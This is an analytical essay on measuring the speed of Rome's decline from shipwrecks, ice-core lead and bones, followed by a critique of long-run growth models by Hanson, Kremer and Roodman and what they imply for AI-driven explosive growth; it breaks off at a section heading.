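Wilson mainly examines a graph of known Mediterranean shipwrecks by century. Historians have used it for decades to measure sea trade, assuming that more sailings produce more wrecks. His updated version covers 1,646 wrecks from before 1500. It shows fewer than half as many wrecks in the fifth century as in the fourth, and another steep drop from the seventh century to the eighth.

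The compiler of an earlier version of the graph placed each wreck at the midpoint of its possible dates, an easy mistake to make with loosely dated evidence. Seventy-six wrecks were described only as "Roman", which he took to mean 150 BC to AD 400, so he dated them all to AD 125. This inflated the second-century total and hid a steep drop from the first century. Wilson instead spread each wreck evenly over its possible years. This assigns about 14 of the 76 wrecks (76 × 100/550) to the second century and reduces that century's total to less than half the first century's.

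After this correction, wrecks appear to decline steeply after AD 100, even though the government was then investing heavily in Rome's harbour and African pottery was spreading widely. Wilson doubts that trade really fell. Divers usually notice a wreck because of a mound of amphorae, the clay jars that held wine and oil. When merchants switched to wooden barrels, which rot, their wrecks became very hard to spot. Divers have also done little work off the North African coast, so voyages to and from Africa are underrepresented. Stone cargoes survive regardless of which containers merchants used, and wrecks carrying stone peak in the third century.

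The fall in shipwrecks after 350 is more believable because evidence on land agrees with it, but the use of barrels makes its size uncertain. Strauss, Wilson and Flohr (2017), in *Shipwrecks Database*, explain that a wreck's date depends almost wholly on its cargo. The agreement between the pottery and shipping records is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because redating a common type of jar would shift both.

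### Lead in the ice

The most precisely dated indicator is lead pollution in Greenland's ice. Roman smelters released lead into the air when they extracted silver from lead ore, and some of it settled on the ice sheet. Historians once relied on 18 ice samples for the period from 1100 BC to AD 800. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 21,000 readings, taken by continuously melting 423 metres of ice core. The readings are dated by counting annual layers, with an error of one or two years.

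In the empire's first two centuries, emissions were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They fell sharply when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, struck in 165, and reached their lowest level during the civil wars and epidemic of the mid-third century. The first major recovery came around 750. By this measure, the decline began 311 years before 476 and had ended by the 280s.

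The amount of lead emitted is much less certain than its date. McConnell and colleagues used an atmospheric model to estimate emissions from the lead in the ice, and their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. This affects the estimated tonnage more than the trend, since the same factor applies to every year. Changes in where lead was emitted can also distort the trend. Each unit of lead emitted east of the Rhine left up to five times as much in Greenland as a unit from the mines of southern Spain, so emissions appear to drop in AD 9, when Rome abandoned some German mines after a military defeat.

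The bigger problem is that lead in the ice tracks silver production, which is only part of the economy. From the late third century to the middle of the fourth, Roman mints worked mainly in gold and copper alloy, so lead levels could be low even when trade was busy. Other indicators suggest a partial recovery in the fourth century, when lead stayed low. Lead levels had already collapsed before the fifth century, so they could not fall much further even if the economy did.

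European bogs hold a second record of the same pollution. Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, compared the lead in peat from 19 sites with about 7,000 ore samples. The average number of ore matches per peat sample fell from 122 for 50 BC to AD 250 to 63 for 250 to 500, and then to 42 for 500 to 1000. They describe the contraction of Roman mining as "neither uniform nor abrupt", whereas McConnell and colleagues call the plague an abrupt transition.

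The peat index can't settle this disagreement because its periods are at least 250 years long, and the earliest includes 85 years after the plague arrived. Delile and colleagues base their view on coins and excavated mines, though some of the mines stayed open on a smaller scale. Researchers also dispute whether peat and ice record the air of a whole continent or mostly that of nearby regions. Recycling is another difficulty. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* raises the possibility that Bronze Age metalworkers reused old objects instead of smelting new ore.

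Put together, the indicators look like this:

| Indicator | Steep fall begins | Size of the fall | Dating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in Greenland ice | 165 | To about a third | 1 to 2 years |
| Rural sites in most of the West | Late third or fourth century | Often by half or more | About a century |
| Shipwrecks | After 350 | Fifth century under half the fourth | 50 to 100 years for better-dated wrecks |
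| Emperors' territory in the West | After 395 | To about a fifth by 476 | 1 to 2 years |
| Population of the city of Rome | After 410, or after 534 | To about a tenth by 550 | Decades |

Lead and territory have the smallest dating errors of the indicators, but they measure the narrowest things. The indicators closest to how most people lived, such as the number and quality of farmhouses, are the hardest to date. A forecaster who wants a precise speed will be tempted to use lead or territory and treat the result as the speed at which the whole society declined.

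### Words, institutions and things

Devereaux sorts the evidence into words, institutions and things, and argues that historians reach different verdicts partly because they look at different kinds of evidence. His "words" category covers language, literature, culture and religion, where continuity is easy to find. The newcomers were a minority almost everywhere they ruled in the West, and most of the people around them kept speaking Latin. The Christian share of the population was still growing in the fourth century and did not shrink when the state collapsed.

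Institutions had a mixed record. The Church thrived, and the new kings kept some Roman traditions, but their states could do much less. City life shrank severely. Devereaux counts population, trade and living standards as "things", and here he finds a catastrophe. He judges that western Europe was meaningfully poorer in 550 than in 350, and much poorer than in 150.

Peter Brown, whose *The World of Late Antiquity* appeared in 1971, led the historians who speak of transformation instead of a fall. Their case is strong, because the eastern half of the empire survived, and Romans and barbarians fought on both sides of most of the wars that broke up the western half. Guy Halsall adds that the people who dismantled the western state were mostly seeking advantage within it and couldn't imagine it ending. Brown also questions how much prosperity there was to lose. In his view, the imperial government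 taxed some regions to supply armies and cities in others, and so worked as a "crude but vigorous pump" that moved goods around a poor economy. When the pump stopped, long-distance traffic dried up, but there had "never been a commercial unity to be destroyed".

In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), a published conversation, the Oxford historians Bryan Ward-Perkins and Peter Heather both oppose this view. Heather makes a political argument that the state paid for its army from provincial taxes, so each lost province meant fewer soldiers and made the next loss more likely. He considers North Africa the worst loss because it was so rich. Ward-Perkins argues from objects that even ordinary people had good pottery, tiled roofs and coins, and then lost them. He was reacting against historians such as Walter Goffart, who called the fall "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand" (quoted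 by Garrick-Mason).

In *The Fall of the Roman Empire; The Fall of Rome* (2005), a joint review of Heather's and Ward-Perkins's books, James O'Donnell called their movement a Counter-Reformation against Brown's Reformation. He noted that Brown's side is strongest among historians of religion, culture and the East, while Heather and Ward-Perkins's side is strongest among historians of war, politics and the West. To some extent, then, the two schools measure different things and could both be right.

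They disagree directly about how rich the empire had been, and here the archaeology supports Ward-Perkins. Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome, consists of some 53 million discarded amphorae, most of which had held olive oil. Such bulk trade doesn't fit an economy that exchanged little beyond luxuries. The hill is weaker evidence of a free market, since the government worked harder to supply Rome than anywhere else, but private tableware from La Graufesenque also travelled widely.

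Historians also disagree about whether the survivors of Rome's fall were worse off. After the Black Death of the 1340s killed perhaps a third of Europeans, those who remained had more land each and lived better. The end of Roman taxes and landlords could also have helped peasants. Devereaux thinks it didn't, because farms had become productive through trade. A farmer who can rely on markets grows what suits the soil and buys the rest. When trade becomes unsafe, he has to grow a little of everything and gets less from the same land. Output per person can then fall along with population, even without any loss of farming knowledge.

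Animal bones support him. They become scarce in Italian deposits after the early fifth century, which suggests that people ate less meat. The average height of cattle fell from about 120 centimetres in Roman times to 112, below the 115.5 of the pre-Roman Iron Age. The evidence from human bones conflicts. In 2007 the economic historian Willem Jongman published a graph of thigh bones that shrank sharply in the fifth century, apparently because nutrition worsened. In 2019 he and two co-authors used a larger collection and found that bodies instead grew as population fell. They suggest that crowding and trade had spread disease in the prosperous centuries. Devereaux suspects that the sample is biased, because rich Romans often cremated their dead, leaving no thigh bones to measure. The loss of goods and trade is well established, but it is still unclear whether it made survivors less healthy.

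### Britain and the East

Britain is Ward-Perkins's most extreme case. Roman rule ended there around 410, and new coins had almost stopped arriving a few years earlier. Within two or three generations people had largely given up wheel-made pottery, mortared stone and coins as money. Ward-Perkins argues that the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. The speed of the decline is hard to measure, partly because coins, which archaeologists would use to date it, were among the first things to disappear.

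Lead in human remains provides a rough check. *Decoding the dead* reports lead levels in cremated bone from Roman Colchester, and most samples exceeded 0.87 parts per million, which indicates pollution from human activity. Lower readings in Britain usually come from prehistoric or early medieval people. Lead exposure in Britain therefore fell back to about prehistoric levels after Roman rule, as one would expect if metalworking and plumbing had declined. This was probably better for people's health, which is another reason not to treat a fall in an indicator as a fall in welfare.

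The eastern empire shared the West's religion, law and technology, and it also lost battles to the Goths, but its state survived. Justin Leidwanger's separate count of eastern shipwrecks, as described by Devereaux, dips modestly in the fourth and fifth centuries, recovers in the sixth and falls sharply only after 650, by which time Arab armies had taken Syria and Egypt. In both halves of the Mediterranean, trade seems to have held up roughly as long as the state kept its territory. That fits Devereaux's view that prosperity depended on political order, but losing trade would also have weakened the state, so each decline probably contributed to the other.

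Recovery time gives the opposite ranking, with the East doing far worse than the West. By Frier's estimates, Gaul, Germany and Spain regained their Roman population by about 1200 and Italy by 1250, but Egypt took until 1850, and Syria and Anatolia until 1875. The East had been more densely settled to begin with, so it had a higher population level to regain, and its later history included new capitals elsewhere, such as Baghdad. Recovery time is a poor measure of how severely a society declined because it depends on what happened over the following thousand years.

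### What people could have noticed

Twine concludes that the vast majority of Romans didn't know they were living through a decline, even after the last emperor had gone. He bases this on a history by Ferdinand Lot, published in English in 1931, but very few ordinary Romans left any record of what they thought. A better approach is to ask how much changed within a lifetime.

By Twine's figures, the city of Rome lost about 2% of its people per decade between the second and fourth centuries, or 10% over 50 years, which a resident could easily miss. If the later decline was steady, someone who was ten in 410 would have seen the city lose more than half its people by the time they turned 60. Few would have lived long enough to remember a change over 50 years, since 47% of boys and 37% of girls who reached ten could expect to live into their fifties. Most people would have had to learn how large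 the population had been from a shrinking number of elders.

Portus, Rome's seaport, went from busy to half abandoned within the lifetime of a docker born in 430. The University of Southampton's *Archaeologists find Roman dockworkers diets reflect decline of the Empire* (2019) reports that the outer harbour was silting up by the middle of the fifth century. Chemical traces in the bones of people buried at the port show that diets changed after the Vandals sacked Rome in 455. *Study examines the food fallout from the Vandal sack of Rome* (2019) adds that people were burying their dead in the port's warehouses and that manual labourers were eating less well than before.

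People can notice a loss without expecting it to last. In *Approaches to the Fate of the Late Antique City* (2021), Salzman follows Rome through five events that Romans called crises, and finds that senators reinvested in the city after each one. They evidently saw the damage and thought it worth repairing. Some people did eventually ask about the longer trend. *The Fall of Rome, and the End of Civilization*, an online essay, quotes a Greek text of 634 in which a speaker asks whether the empire stands as it always had or has been diminished. The text comes from the East, when Arab armies were already advancing, more than 150 years after the western throne fell vacant.

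### Loss of capacity as a benchmark

The fall of the western Roman Empire can help show how fast a complex society can lose capacity, meaning its ability to produce, transport and govern at the level it had reached. It can't be used to estimate how fast an invention will spread, because no new technology caused it. The territory the emperors held in the west and the population of the capital both halved about every 40 years. Some provinces lost most of their manufactured goods in two or three generations. Language and religion continued throughout.

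Societies also seem to lose capacity faster than they build it. In Italy, deposits of animal bone became steadily more common from about 450 BC to AD 50. After a dip and a partial recovery, they fell from a high level in the early fifth century to almost nothing by 650, with the sharpest change between 450 and 550. Losing one link in a trading system can disable many others, and rebuilding the system requires most of its links to work at once. Bones from a single region are weak evidence for a general rule, but forecasters should at least not assume that a society declines at the same speed as it grew.

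These figures come from a farming society that moved goods by sail and ox-cart, and even there collapse was not the only possible outcome, since the eastern empire survived. A modern economy depends on more links and could fail faster, although it can also send food and replacement parts across the world in days. Rome is more useful for showing how averages can hide a collapse. In 450 the collapse was nearly complete for someone living in Britain, while the rural population of Syria was still growing. The wider the area a forecaster averages over, the milder the fall appears, and the loss of the western provinces makes only a small difference to estimates of total world output.

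## Fitting growth rates to the whole of economic history

On a graph of world output over tens of thousands of years, the fall of Rome is a small dip. Only the starts of farming and industry stand out, which is largely why forecasters use them as benchmarks for a possible third acceleration. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted a million years of human population as three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson began describing such waves with an equation that he could extend into the future. Other researchers see one long acceleration in much the same figures, with growth somewhat above the trend during the farming and industrial periods.

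### Output figures from before anyone kept records

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) is based on 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Hanson revised the paper several times, and the figures below come from the May 2000 version unless another date is given.

Most of the 54 points come from population estimates. Nobody measured world output until a century or two ago, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and extra output mostly fed extra people. De Long found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relationship to estimate ancient incomes from population growth, then multiplied them by population to get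 world output.

The method can even get the direction of change wrong. By this method, income per person rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes this comparison and prefers Maddison's figures.

Errors in the population figures probably matter more. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades.

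The oldest figures are even less reliable, so any growth rate for the hunting era is based on very little evidence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two points: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million people around 750,000 BC. The earlier figure comes from genetic evidence, which, as Roodman points out, covers only the breeding population that modern people descend from. There may have been many other people. The later figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Its source multiplies 0.28 people per square kilometre by 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives about 9.7 million people, not half a million.

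### Adding growth modes together

Hanson starts with the steady percentage growth rate that economists usually use to describe a single period. The simplest way to describe several periods at once is to add up several quantities, each growing at its own steady rate. All of them exist from the beginning, but the faster-growing ones start out tiny. Each in turn overtakes the slower ones and sets the growth rate of the whole economy until a faster one overtakes it.

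With four such terms, Hanson got an average error of 1.8%. The doubling times were 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first, second and fourth are easy to identify with hunting, farming and modern industry. The 58-year term dominated from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson suspected that the model needed it only because a plain sum switches between modes too abruptly to follow the slow start of industrialisation.

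He therefore replaced the sum of an old mode x and a new mode y with

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, combination. When a is 1, it is the plain sum again. As a gets very large, the total becomes the larger of x and y, so the economy switches to the new mode at once. Hanson interprets values above 1 as a sign that the new mode substitutes for the old one, and values below 1 as a sign that the two complement each other.

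The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. The ratio of the new mode's weight to the old mode's is (y/x)^a, which grows at a constant rate equal to a times the difference between the two growth rates. The economy's growth rate therefore moves from the old mode's rate to the new mode's along a logistic curve. When the new mode grows much faster than the old, going from 10% to 90% of the way takes about 6.3/a doublings of the new mode, so a larger a means a transition over fewer doublings.

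Here is Hanson's preferred fit, with the 10-to-90 times worked out from his values of a:

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger term | a | 10-to-90 time of the change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | About 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 | About 430 years |

The change to farming took more years than the change to industry, but it was sharp in the sense that it took under three farming doublings. Hanson thinks this makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry takes about 67 industrial doublings. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better tools to farms, so the old economy kept growing alongside the new one, which slowed the change.

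The date of 2020 for the arrival of industry looks odd because it marks the midpoint of the change in the growth rate. On the same curve, a tenth of the change had happened by about 1806, when British industrialisation was well under way, and nine tenths will have happened by about 2234.

The model fits well, with an average error of 1.7%, but it has eight adjustable numbers and only 54 uncertain data points to match. Hanson also fitted a single accelerating curve, which had an average error of 10%. Some of that difference is due to the single curve having far fewer adjustable numbers.

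### Extrapolating to a third acceleration

Hanson's estimate of the next mode assumes that growth will speed up by a factor similar to those of past transitions. Farming's doubling time was about 246 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was about 144 times shorter than farming's. He takes a third ratio from evolution. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and human hunting populations doubled about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, respectively, for the mode after industry.

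At 2.3 weeks per doubling, world output would grow several million times larger in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

To estimate the date, he assumed that each mode raises output by a similar amount before it ends. Farming eventually raised world product by 7.6 doublings over what hunting alone would have produced, and the figure for hunting was 8.9. Industry passed 7.6 doublings in 1976 and 8.9 in 1996.

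Hanson also counted doublings of the industrial term, starting from 2020. Farming was the dominant mode for 7.6 of its own doublings. The same number of industrial doublings, at 6.3 years each, would take about 48 years, so the next mode would arrive in 2067. Using the number of doublings for hunting instead gives 2075. The earliest and latest dates from the two ways of counting are almost a century apart, and the data give no reason to prefer either method.

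People often quote Hanson's forecast without saying which version it comes from, and the versions differ a good deal. The abstract of one version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives the next mode a doubling time "measured in days, not years", though it says the pattern only "weakly suggests" this. The next mode was much slower in his first model, which he announced in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

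| Version | Industrial doubling time | Next doubling time | Date of the next transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 announcement | 15 years | 1 month to 4 years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000, plain sum | 15 years | 0.05 to 4 years | 1963, 2032 or 2066 |
| May 2000, CES (preferred) | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976 or 1996; by the other count, 2067 or 2075 |
| Other version's abstract | Not given | Days | Within a century |

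The dates for May 2000 leave out those based on the growth of animal brains, which run from 2072 to 2162. Most of the spread in the forecast speeds comes from the awkward 58-year mode in the plain sum. That mode splits the change from farming to industry into two small steps, which shortened the doubling time about 15-fold and then about fourfold. Every step in the preferred model shortened it more than 140-fold. If the next step were only fourfold, world output would double every four years, which is slow enough for a person to follow what was happening.

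### How the forecasts have held up

Hanson's dates for a transition to a doubling time of weeks, 1976 and 1996, had both passed by the time he published them, and no such transition happened in either year. The dates fall so early because industry had by then raised output by more than either earlier mode did, although by his own definition the industrial mode had not yet fully arrived. This may mean that modes don't end after a fixed amount of growth. He had only two earlier modes to compare, too few to show what is typical.

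In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson still described the economy as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, or growth of 11% a year. By the logistic calculation above, his preferred model puts growth at about half that rate, 5.5%, in 2020 and has world output multiplying by 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. By Roodman's figures, output only doubled over that period, growing about 3.6% a year.

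The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson because De Long's series includes an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, a rough allowance for new and better goods, which Roodman leaves out. Spread evenly over that period, the allowance adds about 0.7% a year to growth. Adding the same amount to growth after 2000 would raise the actual factor to about 2.3, still well below 2.7. The 19-year doubling time is also longer than the 15 years Hanson gave for his own time, so there is no sign of the economy moving towards a doubling time of six years.

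Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict twentieth-century growth. World output actually grew 37-fold in De Long's series. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred CES model only 22-fold, mainly because it dated the industrial midpoint to 2060 instead of 2020. The CES model did give almost the same industrial doubling time as the full data, 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that it estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. But the close match shows only that the estimate is stable. The doubling time is a projection that can't yet be checked against observed growth, because the world economy has never doubled in six years.

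A part of Hanson's account that doesn't depend on these numbers may be more useful. If a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector, observers could look for it before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson suggests that organised science may have been an early form of the industrial mode. For the next mode, he pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two for decades. He also warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, so most candidates will be false alarms.

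### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

The main alternative has no separate modes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a single feedback loop for nearly all of history. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. Better technology produces more food, which supports more people, who have still more ideas. Growth therefore speeds up as the population gets larger. Applied to the whole economy, with y for its size and g for its growth rate, the model is

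g = s · y^B,

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Anything above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising.

Kremer estimated B from population data at 1.03 or 1.22, depending on the sample. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using output data since 10,000 BC and a method that allows for random shocks. With B at 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%.

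Any positive B has a strange consequence, which takes three short steps to derive. Since g is proportional to y^B, g itself grows at B times the growth rate of y, so

dg/dt = B · g².

It follows that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. Starting from today's growth rate, it therefore reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after

time to divergence = 1 / (B · g).

At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3. It falls by 0.55 a year, so it reaches zero after about 60 years. The economy's first doubling takes 19 years, and the next three take 13, 9 and 6. Infinitely many more doublings occur in the remaining 13 years or so.

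The 60 years come from assuming the equation and putting in a growth rate, so they are not a forecast for the 2080s. Any growth rate gives some finite answer; AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives the example of 1% growth, which leads to infinity in about 200 years. If growth stays at 3%, the formula will still give 60 years next year and every year after that.

Actual fits have behaved rather like this:

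| Fit | Data end | Growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and two colleagues, world population | About 1960 | 13 November 2026 |
| Hanson's comparison curve, world output | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman's method, De Long's output figures | 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman's method, his own output series | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman's method, his own output series | 2019 | 2047 |

The first three dates have passed. The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the final 19 years of data, which pushed the date back by 16 years. Roodman's dates are medians from a range of possible outcomes.

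Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, and says the projection "seems crazy". In his model the economy also loses some of its productive capacity each year, and random shocks can speed it up or set it back by centuries. The model produces a wide spread of possible histories when started in 10,000 BC, and most of the actual figures fall near the middle of that spread. When it is started from 2019, the chance that growth never explodes is only about 1 in 10^69, but that figure holds only if the model's equation continues to apply.

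There are signs that it already has. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher than the model predicted, and growth since 1960 has been lower than predicted. In the simple formula, a median wait of 28 years from 2019 corresponds to growth of about 6.5% a year, but the world economy was growing at little more than half that rate. Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's hyperbola therefore both overestimate growth in recent decades, even though only Hanson's model has sudden changes.

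The best argument for still taking the hyperbola seriously is theoretical. In a model where people, capital and technology all depend on past output, steady growth hardly ever occurs. Economists usually produce it by assuming that something, such as population, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Yet population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Roodman concludes that the last two centuries of steady growth are harder to explain than the long acceleration before them, and could be a temporary departure from it.

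Roodman reads the infinity as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated economy heading to infinity collapsed to zero instead. In his summary, as quoted by Vox, he says world output "might someday spike or plunge or follow complicated paths in between".

### Was growth accelerating before 1700?

Both models have to account for the Industrial Revolution, but only the hyperbolic model implies that growth rates had already been rising for thousands of years. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for this earlier rise in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little. Roodman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied at length in the comments.

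Garfinkel's first complaint is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Christiano largely agreed, and his own arithmetic shows how much the conclusion can depend on a single ancient population estimate. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the population in AD 1 was much larger than historians think, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of acceleration before 1500 mostly disappears.

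Garfinkel also tested for acceleration directly, using population data up to 1700 to estimate the exponent that Roodman calls B. He got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero, which would mean steady growth, is well inside that range. When he gave more weight to observations that covered longer periods, the exponent was above zero, but mostly because of one data point for 10,000 to 5000 BC, around the arrival of farming. The range also stops only just short of Roodman's 0.55, so the test mainly confirms that the data are too poor to decide between steady and accelerating growth.

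More damagingly, a single jump in the growth rate can look like a long acceleration. Garfinkel imagines a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to the whole period would still give a positive B. So a good fit to data that include the Industrial Revolution doesn't show that the growth rate was rising before it.

Roodman had checked whether errors in the ancient data could have skewed his projected date. When he cut his oldest output figures to about a third of their original values and reduced later ones by progressively less, the median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures by the same proportions gave 2043. This is good evidence that a general bias in the ancient figures hardly affects his date. But it doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection, because the jump in modern growth remains in the data after either adjustment.

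Garfinkel had defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as growth proportional to the size of the economy, meaning that B equals 1. Roodman also replied in the discussion that any B above 0 leads to infinity, so evidence against 1 leaves open the important question of whether B is above 0. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also asked for an explicit account of the random errors, since without one nobody can say how far a curve has to miss the data before it counts as wrong. Garfinkel agreed that he hadn't given one, but thought that with data this bad, a result that depended on such details would deserve little weight anyway.

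The two sides also disagree about what uneven growth means. Archaeologists have estimated regional populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Their graphs often show a burst of growth, apparently as intensive agriculture began, followed by a flat or falling population. Garfinkel takes this as weak evidence against a steady acceleration. Christiano had simulated various models that combine smooth acceleration with random shocks, and individual runs looked much like these graphs, with bursts that an observer could easily mistake for separate eras. He also doubted that radiocarbon counts can track population when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for the question.

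Christiano thinks the smoother model should be the default. A model with three growth modes has more adjustable parameters, and growth rose gradually after 1500, the best-documented period, which looks nothing like a switch between two fixed rates. He added that the idea of two great revolutions is partly folklore from the same unreliable sources. Garfinkel replied that a change of mode could easily take several centuries, especially worldwide, so the gradual rise after 1500 fits both models.

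Garfinkel relies more on historical evidence about how people produced things. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants, eaten by people and animals or burned as wood, which limited how much anyone could make or move. Much of the growth came from clearing land and adopting new crops. China's population rose quickly after 1500 largely because maize and potatoes from the Americas grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. Kremer's model treats a population surge as a sign of more ideas, but this one owed more to transatlantic shipping. By one set of estimates, Chinese income per person also fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840.

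The location of the Industrial Revolution is also hard to explain with a model based on population. It started in Britain, when China had something like 30 times as many people and few signs of faster invention. Christiano replies that the model works on a scale of centuries, and that a gap of several hundred years between regions is well within its random variation. This is a fair defence, but a model that can be off by 500 years for a whole civilisation is little help in predicting whether an acceleration will come in 2040 or 2140.

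Total output may not show some of these changes. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, pointed out that a superb improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Technology could have improved for centuries, steadily or in bursts, without clearly affecting the figures that all these models use.

### Another acceleration on either account

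Garfinkel, Roodman and Christiano all accept that growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution, that the figures for earlier periods are very poor, and that history gives no good reason to rule out another rise. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and puts significant weight on the possibility that the episodes are over. Garfinkel thinks that someone who was sure of the growth-mode account, and knew only that growth had jumped twice before, should probably give a third jump better than even odds. He writes that we should be prepared for a possible further rise whichever view is right.

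Roodman also noticed that, if the pattern continues, Hanson's growth modes lead to much the same outcome as the hyperbola. A mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks would complete eight doublings in about four months. The next mode, about 144 times faster, would double output in under three hours, and the one after that in about a minute. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues on similar grounds that his case for explosive growth this century would be somewhat weaker but would still hold if the hyperbola turned out to be wrong. He grants that there is no strong reason why the timing of successive modes should follow any pattern.

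Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give the distant past compared with recent experience. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, an essay of November 2026, the economist Basil Halperin notes that over a million years, the time world output takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to about 35. Income per person in the United States, however, has grown at a steady 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Halperin asks which of these two trends a forecaster should start from, and leaves the question open.

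His two starting points look further apart than they are because they measure different things. The 35-year doubling time corresponds to 2% growth, the American rate per person. Total world output, the quantity that accelerated over the long run, doubled in the 19 years after 2000. Steady growth in American incomes is therefore at most indirect evidence against a hyperbola in world output. Better evidence is that growth in world output stopped accelerating around the middle of the twentieth century. The world economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, about once every 20 years. With B at 0.55, those doublings should have tripled its growth rate, but it hasn't risen. Christiano accepts that several decades without acceleration make continued stagnation more likely than the long-run pattern alone would suggest.

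The most likely reason for the slowdown is that Kremer's loop broke when extra output stopped producing as many extra people to come up with ideas. For most of history, as Roodman explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to larger populations. Over the past century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children as living standards rose. AI Impacts notes that for world output to double much faster than every 10 to 20 years, either birth rates would have to change radically or machines would have to take over human work. If companies could turn output into AI systems that do research as directly as farmers once turned food into more people, the loop would resume, without the delay of raising children. The long-run data can't show whether AI will be able to do this, but they give some idea of what might follow if it did.

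They also bear on how much warning there would be of another acceleration. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases appear to be between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, where the data are worst. It never happened during industrial growth. If the next acceleration resembles the Industrial Revolution, world output should double in four years before it doubles in one, and governments would see the faster growth in their ordinary statistics. They might not see it there if the acceleration is more like the change to farming.

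## Turning the Industrial Revolution into a growth forecast

Forecasters who want one well-measured acceleration usually turn to the Industrial Revolution, because historians have much better figures for Britain than for the ancient world economy. The economist Matt Clancy gives the usual figures, in which British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. Income doubles in about 990 years at the first rate and about 68 years at the second.

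The second rate is almost 15 times the first, and people who expect AI to cause explosive growth often cite that ratio. Their critics find growth of 20% a year unbelievable because it is so far outside historical experience. They usually answer that a critic in the 1700s would have wrongly rejected industrial growth for the same reason, and that if growth once rose about fifteenfold, nobody should dismiss a tenfold rise today. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* discusses growth in world output of 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate, and finds no good economic reason to rule it out. At those rates, output doubles every 2.6 to 3.8 years.

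### The fifteenfold rise

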